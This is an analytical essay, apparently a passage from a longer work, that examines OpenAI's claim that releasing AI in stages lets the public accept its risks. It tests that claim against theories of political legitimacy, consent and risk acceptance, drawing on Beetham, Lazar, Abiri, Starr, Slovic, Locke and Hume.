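# The public legitimacy of AI, and whether releasing it widely leads citizens to accept its risks

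## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems to the public and learning from each release. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, regards the practice as its own discovery, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defends it on two grounds. The first is safety, since developers find out how a system fails, and how people abuse it, by watching people use it. The second is that if AI arrives in steps, ordinary people can encounter it early, learn what it does well and badly, and decide together which risks to accept. A stronger version of the second argument is that AI is legitimate, meaning that someone has the right to impose its risks, only if citizens take an active part in that decision.

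The argument moves between using AI and participating in decisions about it, which are easy to confuse. Using AI means operating a product for one's own purposes, such as asking a chatbot to explain a medical bill. Participation means taking part in a decision about AI, such as whether a company may release a system or what the system may do for a stranger who asks. A daily user of ChatGPT may never have taken part in any decision about it, and a legislator can vote on an AI bill without ever having opened a chatbot.

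### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The history starts in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write several coherent paragraphs on a topic the user chose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It therefore held back the full model and published a much smaller version. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and that the delay would mainly give the field more time to talk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

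In May 2019 OpenAI replaced the refusal with "staged release". It would publish a family of models gradually, from small to large, so that people had time to assess each one, discuss its implications for society and study its effects before the next came out. By the company's later count, OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model had 1,558 million, so the first release was only 8% of its size, as MIT Technology Review noted at the time.

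While the public had access to the small models, selected researchers studied the large ones. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI reported work from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Software detected machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. The company still planned to publish the full model within a few months, though it said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It later released the full model.

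Most of the people who learned anything from these stages were researchers and programmers. Using GPT-2 at its release required knowing how to run the model, although by May an enthusiast had built a website where anyone could type to it.

In 2023, when the public already had ChatGPT, Altman brought the case for gradual release to a much larger audience. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published that year, he argued for a gradual approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that this approach gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, "personally experience the benefits and downsides", adapt the economy and write regulation. It also lets people collectively "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". He added that planning in a vacuum was very difficult,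 because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, and that releasing weaker systems would leave fewer situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Altman repeated the point in 2025, writing in *Three Observations* that OpenAI launched products "early and often" partly so that society and the technology could evolve together. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published the same year, gave a theory of why this works. OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a sudden moment, which it could only practise for by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had handled GPT-2 this way. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems, where the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

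Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, publicly objected to the company's retelling of this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because the company had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of this rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. He also worried that the retelling seemed meant to set up a burden of proof under which the company keeps shipping unless anyone with a concern can show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

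The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI warned then of near-term misuses of a text generator and did not mention a leap to AGI, and its definition of staged release reads much like its later accounts of iterative deployment. But the company's account has some support too, because the February decision came before any plan for stages. OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the May plan as a revision of the earlier stance.

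The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people know only in hindsight that GPT-2 was harmless, and that OpenAI released it in steps to test that guess while the company could still turn back. He approves of the practice only if developers also use it to learn when to stop releasing. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but in the same sentence credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The dispute is now less about dates than about whether holding a model back is part of iterative deployment or the habit that iterative deployment replaced.

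### The wording of 2026

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman was still describing early release as a way for people to "form intuitions". By April 2026 he asked more of them, writing in *Our principles* that society has to grapple with every new level of AI as it arrives, learn what it can do, find a place for it and decide together how to go on. Euronews (2026) compared this with the company's earlier charter, in which OpenAI had declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. I think the emphasis shifted from OpenAI looking after people's interests to people looking after their own, although the company never withdrew the earlier promise.

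In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that people, institutions and societies should shape the future along with AI companies. They also asked for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

The latest statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, treat human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. In an accompanying post, printed in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says society "will have to decide" soon how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He names no procedure for the decision and calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details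 will matter a lot. In 2023 the public's task was to find out what it wanted from AI, and Altman now also asks it how far AI should go.

### The argument in five steps

None of these documents sets out the whole argument in order. Assembled from them, with the stronger claim about legitimacy supplying the two ends, it runs like this:

1. AI needs the public's active acceptance. It will change the lives of people who never asked for it and may endanger them, so the mere absence of protest is not enough. Altman came close to this in 2023, when he wrote that humanity should determine its own future and that major decisions call for public consultation.
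2. Early release lets people meet AI while the stakes are low. Weaker systems come out first, and society can still correct the mistakes it makes with them.
3. Meeting AI builds awareness of its benefits and risks. The step relies on direct experience, first-hand contact with the technology, as distinct from information about it.
4. Awareness leads people to accept reasonable risks. Having seen both sides, they judge some dangers worth bearing for the sake of the benefits and refuse others.
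5. Risks that people have accepted in this way are legitimately imposed. The developer may expose the public to them because the public, knowing what it was dealing with, agreed.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are claims about what happens in the world, so history, experiments and surveys can provide evidence about them. Steps 1 and 5 are claims about what is right. In step 5, "legitimately" means that a company has an actual right to impose the risks. Whether people believe it has that right is a separate, sociological question. People accept a risk when they tolerate or approve of it, but they consent to it only when they agree knowingly and freely and could have refused.

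Step 4 also depends on what counts as a reasonable risk. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Altman's answer from a podcast interview. He said the world should accept "some bad things" for the benefits of AI and for people's agency. He would not severely restrict access to AI, even if doing so prevented every major hack, scam and misuse. He would accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not catastrophic ones. Altman is saying that people should accept such risks, while Step 4 predicts that they will do so once they have first-hand experience of AI.

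Altman's 2023 essay attaches a condition to the second step. He said the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift" at some point, and OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous release. His examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race. According to the 2025 document, OpenAI might then test systems in secure settings, limit access to trusted users, or release tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. In each case, the general public would no longer have direct access to the newest system. In both texts, OpenAI judges when to make the change.

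### Three things called "democratic"

OpenAI's statements attach the word "democratic" to wide access, to a say in design and to power over decisions, and these can come apart.

In the 2023 phrase "democratized access", democratizing AI means giving people access to it. Altman expected this to lead to more research, more benefits and less concentrated power. Reducing the concentration of power has since become central to his case. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports his view, from September 2026, that humanity must find a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one company or person use it to impose a worldview on everybody else.

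OpenAI offered the public a say in design through its "democratic inputs to AI" grant, which paid for experiments in deciding democratically how models behave, and by inviting comment on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. In *Our principles*, Altman extends this to power over decisions, writing that OpenAI must not only give everyone access but also ensure that key decisions about AI go through democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) combines access with power in saying that adults should use AI on their own terms, "within broad bounds defined by society".

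A person who objects to an AI system but has only access to it can stop using it, and the system stays on the market. If she has a say, she can tell the company what is wrong, and the company may or may not act on it. If citizens have power over the decision to release it, they can stop the release.

### The expert-led alternative

Under the rival view, centralised expert development, one or a few closely supervised bodies build the most powerful systems, and experts decide what to build and release. The argument for it is that experts can recognise dangers which ordinary use seldom reveals, and that a few developers are easier to hold to account. Altman has described an extreme form, in which a single San Francisco laboratory controls AI and decides how to distribute the benefits. According to The Free Press Journal's *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*, he called this "completely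 unacceptable", though he understood why people hold the view. He was speaking about his differences with Anthropic, a competing developer, but the proposals of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, look rather different from that description. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which could require tests and audits of AI models and block or reverse their release. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* adds that on 30 November 2026, the day of OpenAI's own statement, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. The public would still use AI under such a scheme, but only after experts answerable to a government had allowed its release.

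## What would make the power of AI legitimate?

The argument for wide release begins with the claim that AI needs the public's active acceptance. Testing that claim first requires knowing whose power is in question. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in the age of AI, describes AI's legitimacy as "entirely derivative, borrowed from the humans and institutions" that build it and rely on it. The power belongs to the company that decides what a chatbot may answer, or to the agency that lets software reject an application for benefits.

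Most business decisions, such as a bakery changing its bread, need no special justification. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. He thinks the demand for legitimacy becomes strict when the stakes are high and the powerful govern, meaning that they set and enforce an institution's norms. Small effects can add up to this kind of power. A platform's decision to promote one person's post hardly matters, but the rule it applies to everyone's posts can shape a country's public debate. A chatbot that millions of people ask about politics has power more like the platform's than the bakery's.

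### The belief and the right

The German sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people under it believed that it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that he traced this belief to long tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality, and thought it made a social order steadier than self-interest or habit could. This is called sociological legitimacy, whereas normative legitimacy is the actual right to rule, which a government may lack even if everybody obeys it.

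People can believe that a government has the right to use an AI system when it doesn't, or stop believing it when it does. Suppose a housing ministry lets an AI system decide who gets help with rent. In one country, the minister had no legal power to do this and the system wrongly refuses one claim in ten, but officials hide the errors and nearly everyone trusts the system. In a second country, parliament approved the system, the rules are public and a tribunal quickly corrects mistakes. Then a false rumour spreads that the software favours supporters of the governing party, and people stop trusting it.

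In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy is whatever people believe, the powerful can manufacture it with publicity, and the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 would have to be explained by poor public relations. He proposed testing instead whether a power can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. For example, the British electoral system lost legitimacy because its results drifted away from the share of votes cast, in a society that believed in representation. This happened before the public noticed, so an opinion poll taken at the time would have missed it.

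Beetham's test has three levels:

- The holders of power acquire and use it according to established rules.
- Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules. They cover where authority rightfully comes from, what qualities its holders need, and whether the arrangement serves a general interest.
- The ruled express consent through actions that their society recognises as consent, such as voting or swearing allegiance.

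An AI company easily meets the first level, legality, where few laws apply to it. The second is harder to meet, because few societies share the belief that building a capable product entitles a company to decide what other people may learn about politics. For the third, Beetham counts actions that express consent even when people take them out of self-interest, but whether opening a chatbot account expresses consent depends on what consent requires.

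Beetham wrote as a social scientist, so he measured power against the standards of the society he was studying. A philosopher could still object that those standards are bad. But his test is enough to show that public tolerance of the risks does not alone make wide release legitimate. A company that persuades people to tolerate its risks has changed their attitudes, but it may still lack any justification that fits their beliefs about who should decide.

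### One decision, three tests

Scholars of the European Union distinguish more finely between kinds of legitimacy, because the Union's institutions are remote from voters but often make useful rules. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that are good for the people. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between participation and results. She judges that process by its effectiveness, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

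An AI company might stop its chatbot from comparing the parties' programmes five weeks before a national election. Anyone who asked for a comparison would then get a short refusal and a link to the electoral authority.

The output test is whether the change benefits voters. It does if the chatbot had been inventing policies, but if the chatbot had been accurate, people who will never read a manifesto have lost a useful source.

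Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens had any control over the rule, directly or through a parliament or an electoral body. A survey of subscribers would not be enough, because people who have never used the chatbot also have a stake in the election.

Throughput covers how the company made the change. An executive might have made it overnight, or the company might have announced it in advance, given reasons, heard from small parties as well as large ones, treated them alike and offered a way to challenge the rule.

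The overnight change may remove many falsehoods and still fail on input and throughput. Schmidt's work suggests that input and output can partly compensate for each other, so people may forgive thin participation when the results are good. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, calls good procedure, or throughput, indispensable but no substitute for the other two. Consulting widely and publishing records of its changes would not give a company a mandate from voters. But a leaked email showing that one party's lobbyist drafted the rule would discredit even an accurate chatbot.

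### Good behaviour without authority

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for making a system pursue the right objectives and behave safely. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that success at this would leave open the question of legitimacy, or by what right someone chose those objectives. Even if a chatbot discussed every political party fairly, citizens could still ask who appointed the company as the judge of fairness. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, and he expects people to resist even a perfectly benevolent system if they do not recognise the authority behind it.

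Abiri uses social media platforms as his evidence. They gave people easy ways to speak, organise and reach an audience, and the public came to question why a handful of firms should decide what gets seen. Some companies responded by setting up bodies modelled on courts. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions and publishes the reasons for its rulings. Abiri thinks such bodies can make the way a company moderates speech more acceptable, but cannot justify the company having that power at all.

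The comparison is weaker than his argument requires. Social media companies succeeded at spreading access, but that did not make their platforms aligned. Critics also blamed the platforms for addictive design and for spreading stereotypes, so some of the anger may have been about their effects rather than their authority. Usefulness did not protect the platforms from a dispute over their authority, but the episode cannot show how people would respond to a system that was useful and also did little harm.

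Abiri looks to law for the remedy and distinguishes "thin" from "thick" legality. Thin legality means public, stable rules that professionals apply consistently. Thick legality adds public authorship, so that people can see the rules as made by institutions that represent them. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy of controversial policies, including censorship of online speech. The effect was smaller than that of fair treatment, but it still suggests that public acceptance of a power is weak evidence that the power is rightful.

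From this he draws three principles for regulators.

*Integration* means placing the rules for AI in institutions that a society already treats as authoritative. The rules could be a statute for a government system, or an industry code supervised by a regulator for a private chatbot. Anthropic steers its models with a written set of principles, and Abiri builds on this method in a version of integration called public constitutional AI. A public body would adopt the principles, publish its reasons and periodically reopen them for revision.

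*Familiarity* means that ordinary people can find the rules, understand them and predict how they will apply. This requires plain language, stable categories and notice before important changes. Explanations should also take a form that people in each country trust, such as a reasoned ruling or a public hearing.

*Contestation* means that a person can challenge a decision, someone impartial reconsiders it by a published deadline, and the review can lead to corrections of both the decision and the rule behind it.

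In the election example, a regulator would adopt the rule on political answers, voters would learn of it before the campaign, and a small party could appeal against it to someone outside the company. A person who talks to a chatbot every day may not know who can change its rules or where to complain, so the experience people gain from wide release does not give them the kind of familiarity Abiri means.

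He admits that all of this can become a formality, with appeals that never change an outcome and consultations that nobody reads. He also says that law cannot create trust.

### Reasons and fair hearings

Lazar asks for more than recognition, because he is writing about the actual right to exercise power. He considers what power is used for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. The powerful must pursue justified ends. They must stay within limits, follow public rules, treat like cases alike and answer to people who can challenge and replace them. They must also have authority, which for governing power he grounds in democratic authorisation rather than in doing the job well.

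Lazar derives a duty to explain from this. People cannot authorise a power, or withdraw their authorisation, if they cannot tell how its holders use it. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. He may be a real constable, but neither he nor anyone else can prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has not given him any authority. The same applies to a company or agency whose decisions nobody outside can trace.

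An explanation meets this duty if a reasonably competent citizen could use it to work out whether those in power are acting legitimately. It should state which rules the system applied, what evidence it relied on, whether a trivial change would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom, in a chain that runs back to the public. It need not describe the mathematics of a neural network. In Australia's "Robodebt" affair, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. The explanation that came out in court was simple. The system had averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

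In a later version of the paper, Lazar applied the standard to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When GPT-4 refused a request, the refusal could have come from its original training, its later tuning or a separate filter, and its refusals only loosely matched the company's vague terms of service. OpenAI later published its Model Spec, which partly addresses the complaint by stating the rules, but the company is still the final authority behind them.

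Lazar also says the explanation is due to the whole political community, because a power that nobody authorised wrongs everyone with a share in deciding who governs. Someone who never uses AI is therefore owed an explanation too. Most other writers think first of the person whose loan or visa the system refused.

Fair procedure also affects how people feel about decisions that go against them. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority lets them speak, appears neutral, treats them with respect and gives reasons they can follow. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) traces this research to the 1970s and reports two studies that extend it to algorithms.

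In the first study, from 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group. People did not think the algorithm fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and overrule it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued having control, or they may have experimented and found that the algorithm had already picked the best division. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the study cannot separate these explanations. In the second study, from 2022, Waldman and Martin found that people rejected decisions made on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds, even when the outcome was good. When the grounds were sound, people judged favourable decisions more legitimate than unfavourable ones.

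These findings suggest that the public cares about more than results. In some of the older research, people cared about being heard even after the outcome was final, so a company could exploit this by listening to people only after it has decided, to gain their goodwill. Tyler's evidence is about acceptance, and a procedure can produce acceptance without giving people any influence. Lazar may be right that rightful power requires explanation, but in Lee's research, explanation alone did little to make people feel fairly treated.

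### "Social permission"

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the industry had to do something useful with AI (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). Otherwise, he said, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on producing tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. He wanted to see improvements in health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses large and small.

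In Scharpf's terms this is output legitimacy. Nadella's remark treats permission as something the industry already has and could lose through poor results, but he did not say who gave it or how anyone could take it back. He was speaking about electricity, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a complete theory of who may impose the risks of AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers* plausibly suggests that the public has so far tolerated the resources technology companies use, and that citizens and governments may push back if AI starts to look like a wasteful luxury. People can tolerate this use of resources without anyone having asked them.

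The philosopher Sune Holm, whom Wielinga and Buijsman criticise, defends the outcome-based view. He argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that refers patients for treatment. Most people would choose a treatment that works over one that a doctor can explain. Lazar accepts the example but considers it special, because trials can measure whether the treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. When an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, and the judge keeps him in jail, nobody can find out what he would have done. A company's interests may also differ from those of the people its system affects.

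So good results can justify an AI system most easily where outsiders can check them and both sides have the same interests. The election chatbot partly meets the first condition, because researchers can test it for false statements. They cannot test in the same way whether voters were better off hearing less about the parties, because that depends on what one thinks a campaign is for.

### Must every citizen take part?

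None of this shows that citizens must be active. Wielinga and Buijsman argue most directly that they should be. If participation matters only because it improves AI, they reason, it becomes unnecessary once experts do better alone. They instead base the case for participation on how people stand towards one another, and call their argument relational.

The argument begins with research on fair treatment. When an authority listens to people and shows that it takes their needs seriously, they feel that they count, and being ignored damages their self-respect. This shows that people value a hearing, but not that they have a right to one. The main support comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. Social media feeds, search engines, credit scores and software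 for detecting welfare fraud all set such conditions. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants often introduced algorithms on their own authority, so the citizens affected had no part in the decision. To end the domination, those citizens need a share of control, even if their involvement doesn't improve the software.

The strongest reply accepts the value of equal standing but denies that everyone must be active to secure it. Citizens can control power through representatives they choose and can remove. Wielinga and Buijsman concede much of this. They say a system does not dominate people insofar as an elected government ordered it, and they ultimately ask for "effective representation". Lazar's standard is similar. Those in power must be able to explain themselves when asked, and it is enough that a reasonably competent citizen could check.

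A duty to take part would also fall hardest on people with little time or money, as Wielinga and Buijsman themselves worry. Someone too ill to work may be the person most affected by a benefits algorithm and the least able to sit on a committee about it. They suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent those who cannot attend. Taken literally, the requirement that every citizen be active would also let one person deprive any law of legitimacy by choosing not to take part.

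Representation leaves gaps in democratic control over AI. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that democratic states already provide the control that campaigners want. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a parliament that requires watermarks on AI-generated text has not thereby decided that firms may replace their translators with AI. A legislature can also overlook a minority, which may remain dominated under a law that the majority supports. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore want the groups most exposed to a system to have their own representatives, whose views carry weight.

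The reply therefore defeats the claim that every citizen must take part, but a company can rely on it only where an authorised body has dealt with the question. A parliament that has never discussed what chatbots may say about elections has not delegated the matter to the company with the most popular chatbot, and having many users does not amount to delegation either. A citizen who never opens the chatbot still needs a legislature or regulator that can overrule the company, reasons for the rule that she can look up, and a way to object that might change it, even though she may never use any of these during the election.

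## Does using AI amount to accepting its risks?

A company without a mandate from any legislature might still claim one from its customers. People use chatbots voluntarily, so those who keep using them have apparently judged that the benefits are worth the dangers. The fifth step of the argument for wide release relies on this reasoning, because it treats the risks people have accepted as risks a developer may rightfully impose.

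### Reading acceptance from behaviour

The best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), in which the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how safe a technology has to be. He assumed that society had already arrived at acceptable balances between benefit and accidental death "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, an analyst can infer what risks people accept from how many of them die from an activity and what they gain from it, without asking them. This approach is called revealed preference.

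Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, went back over Starr's calculations. He had compared miners' wages with their accident rates. He had also estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for a range of activities, keeping voluntary ones, such as skiing, apart from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. He reported three patterns, which he cautiously called "interesting points":

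- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk that people accept, R, grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, B, or R ∝ B³. An activity that brings twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous.
- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick. As travel by car became safer, for example, more people took it up, until nearly everyone took part and the risk levelled off close to that of disease.

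Otway and Cohen used Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit. A miner's wage pays mostly for his work, and danger accounts for at most a tenth of a typical industrial wage. When they subtracted $2 an hour as the price of the work alone, the rest of the pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. In their best fit for voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, but that curve rested on only three data points. The two curves also crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them.

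The estimates of benefit were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the recorded output of the utilities, and did not claim that either figure was correct. Under the cube rule, in which acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference becomes a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. Any attempt to put a dollar value on the benefit of a chatbot would be uncertain in the same way.

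They also doubted that rising use of a technology shows approval of its risks. Car travel in America grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold, so people may have driven more just because they could afford cars. AI use could likewise rise because chatbots are free, phones come with them, or employers expect people to use them.

Otway and Cohen acknowledge that behaviour has one advantage as evidence, which is that it comes from actual decisions rather than answers in a laboratory. But accident statistics record how dangerous an activity is, while people decide according to how dangerous they think it is, so someone who runs a risk without knowing about it has not accepted it.

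### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues used questionnaires instead of accident records. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each.

If society had already struck the right balance, the participants should have found the existing risks about right. They mostly thought the risks were too high, and they saw little systematic relation between the risks of the 30 items and their benefits. The levels of risk they considered acceptable did rise with the benefits, which fit Starr's idea better. The participants were willing to accept more risk in return for more benefit, but they did not think society had struck the right balance between the two.

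The seventy-six respondents all belonged to a civic organisation, so they do not represent the public, and they could say that everything should be safer without giving anything up. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that later studies consistently found the same dissatisfaction with most risks. This eases the concern about the sample, but not the concern that people can ask for more safety in a survey without giving anything up for it.

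The participants also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to two underlying dimensions:

- *Dread* is high for risks that frighten people, typically because they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal.
- *Unknown* is high for risks that people understand poorly, because they are unfamiliar or because the harm comes late.

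Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on all nine qualities. In later work, dread mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected annual deaths much more closely.

This makes Starr's factor of 1,000 harder to interpret. People tend to see voluntary hazards as controllable and well known too, so he may have attributed the combined effect of all three to voluntariness. It also makes it harder to infer that people who use AI accept its risks. A woman who drafts a letter with a chatbot takes a familiar risk, which she can control by rereading the letter. The risk that criminals could use AI to shut down her hospital is involuntary, beyond her control and possibly deadly. Her willingness to risk a bad letter is no evidence that she accepts the risk of such an attack.

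Otway came to distrust this research as well. According to Slovic and his co-authors, Otway and a colleague, Thomas, argued in 1982 that disputes over risk are really about the legitimacy of the institutions that decide and about who gets the hazards and who gets the benefits. Slovic and his co-authors replied that understanding how people think about risk still helps policymakers, even if it cannot settle everything. That seems fair, but Otway's objection bears more directly on AI, because researchers can find in a survey that people would put up with a risk without asking them whether a company may impose it.

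### What consent requires

Unlike tolerance, consent would make the wide release of AI legitimate, provided that people understand the risks, agree freely and are able to refuse. Users rarely say explicitly that they accept these risks, so the claim that they consent depends on counting their use of AI as agreement.

The English philosopher John Locke faced the same difficulty with governments. He held in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting, yet few people swear an oath to their government. His solution was tacit consent, which a person gives by enjoying the benefits of a territory, even by travelling freely on its highway. Justice Harvard's *Consenting Adults*, a lecture summary, applies the idea to taxes, saying that people who choose to live in a society agree to obey the tax laws that a majority passes. A defender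 of wide release could argue that people who enjoy the benefits of AI tacitly consent to its risks.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that people consent to a government by staying in its country. Hume argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to leave. Saying that he consents by staying, Hume wrote, is like saying that a man consents to the captain's rule by remaining on a ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left.

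Teaching notes from Pomona College distinguish this argument from another of Hume's. In the other argument, people born under a government usually believe they owe it allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to infer from their conduct a choice they don't think they have. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not think she is deciding whether its developer may build a more dangerous model, so she cannot be expressing a decision about that by asking.

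A legal dispute shows how the conditions of consent apply to AI. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that one side may choose to consult AI, and the other then has to react. For example, a landlord might have a chatbot write a claim against a tenant who avoids AI altogether, and the tenant would have to respond to it.

Accepting a risk requires knowing about it. A landlord who uses a chatbot to write a claim against a tenant may have read that chatbots sometimes invent court cases, but the tenant may not even know that a chatbot wrote the claim. Neither can know about dangers that the developer has yet to discover, and ordinary use seldom reveals the rare ones.

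The landlord is also free if he could have written the claim himself or paid a lawyer. His secretary is less free if he gives her more work than she can manage without AI. Although she could resign, her position is much the same as that of Hume's peasant.

The tenant's situation fails the test of refusal. She can decline to use a chatbot, but she may lose her home if she ignores the claim.

Using AI can amount to consent, within limits. A landlord who knows that chatbots make mistakes and has an alternative, but uses a chatbot anyway, has agreed to the risk of losing his own case. Much everyday use is probably like this. But the landlord has no authority to accept risks on the tenant's behalf.

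This also answers the question Beetham's test left open. Society recognises opening a chatbot account as agreeing to a service, but not as approving the risks for everybody else. Altman wants the world to accept only risks that are bounded and understood. People can consent to risks of that kind, but the world whose acceptance he wants includes the tenant.

### The people who never chose

The gap grows when a risk is rare and large. If the wide release of an AI system creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that harms 10 million non-users, the expected number of victims is 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 a year. Even if every user freely decided that the system was worth having, nobody would have consulted the people harmed.

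The figure is an average, and in almost every year the event would harm nobody. The chance of ten years passing without the event is 0.9999¹⁰, or about 99.9%. An analyst who followed Starr's method would most likely find no victims in a decade of accident records, see that the number of users was rising, and conclude that there was hardly any risk to accept.

Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit. If users knowingly accept a 1-in-10,000 risk for themselves, his ratio suggests that people would tolerate only a 1-in-10-million risk from an involuntary hazard. For the 10 million non-users, that means one expected victim a year instead of 1,000. Otway and Cohen showed that the ratio is unreliable, but even Starr did not think that the risks people choose for themselves set the standard for risks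 that others impose on them.

People impose risks on strangers all the time, which is a good argument against requiring everyone's individual consent. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and driving would end if every pedestrian had to consent. But buying a car does not by itself give someone the right to drive. Legislatures set speed limits and require insurance, and courts punish careless drivers. Pedestrians have a say in those rules even if they have never owned a car.

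Non-users may also benefit from AI, for instance through a new medicine. This is a reason, possibly a strong one, to think that they ought to accept the risk, but it does not show that they have agreed to it.

### Society as a laboratory

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a way to judge such risks without asking every person. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is then an experiment on society, whether or not anyone describes it that way.

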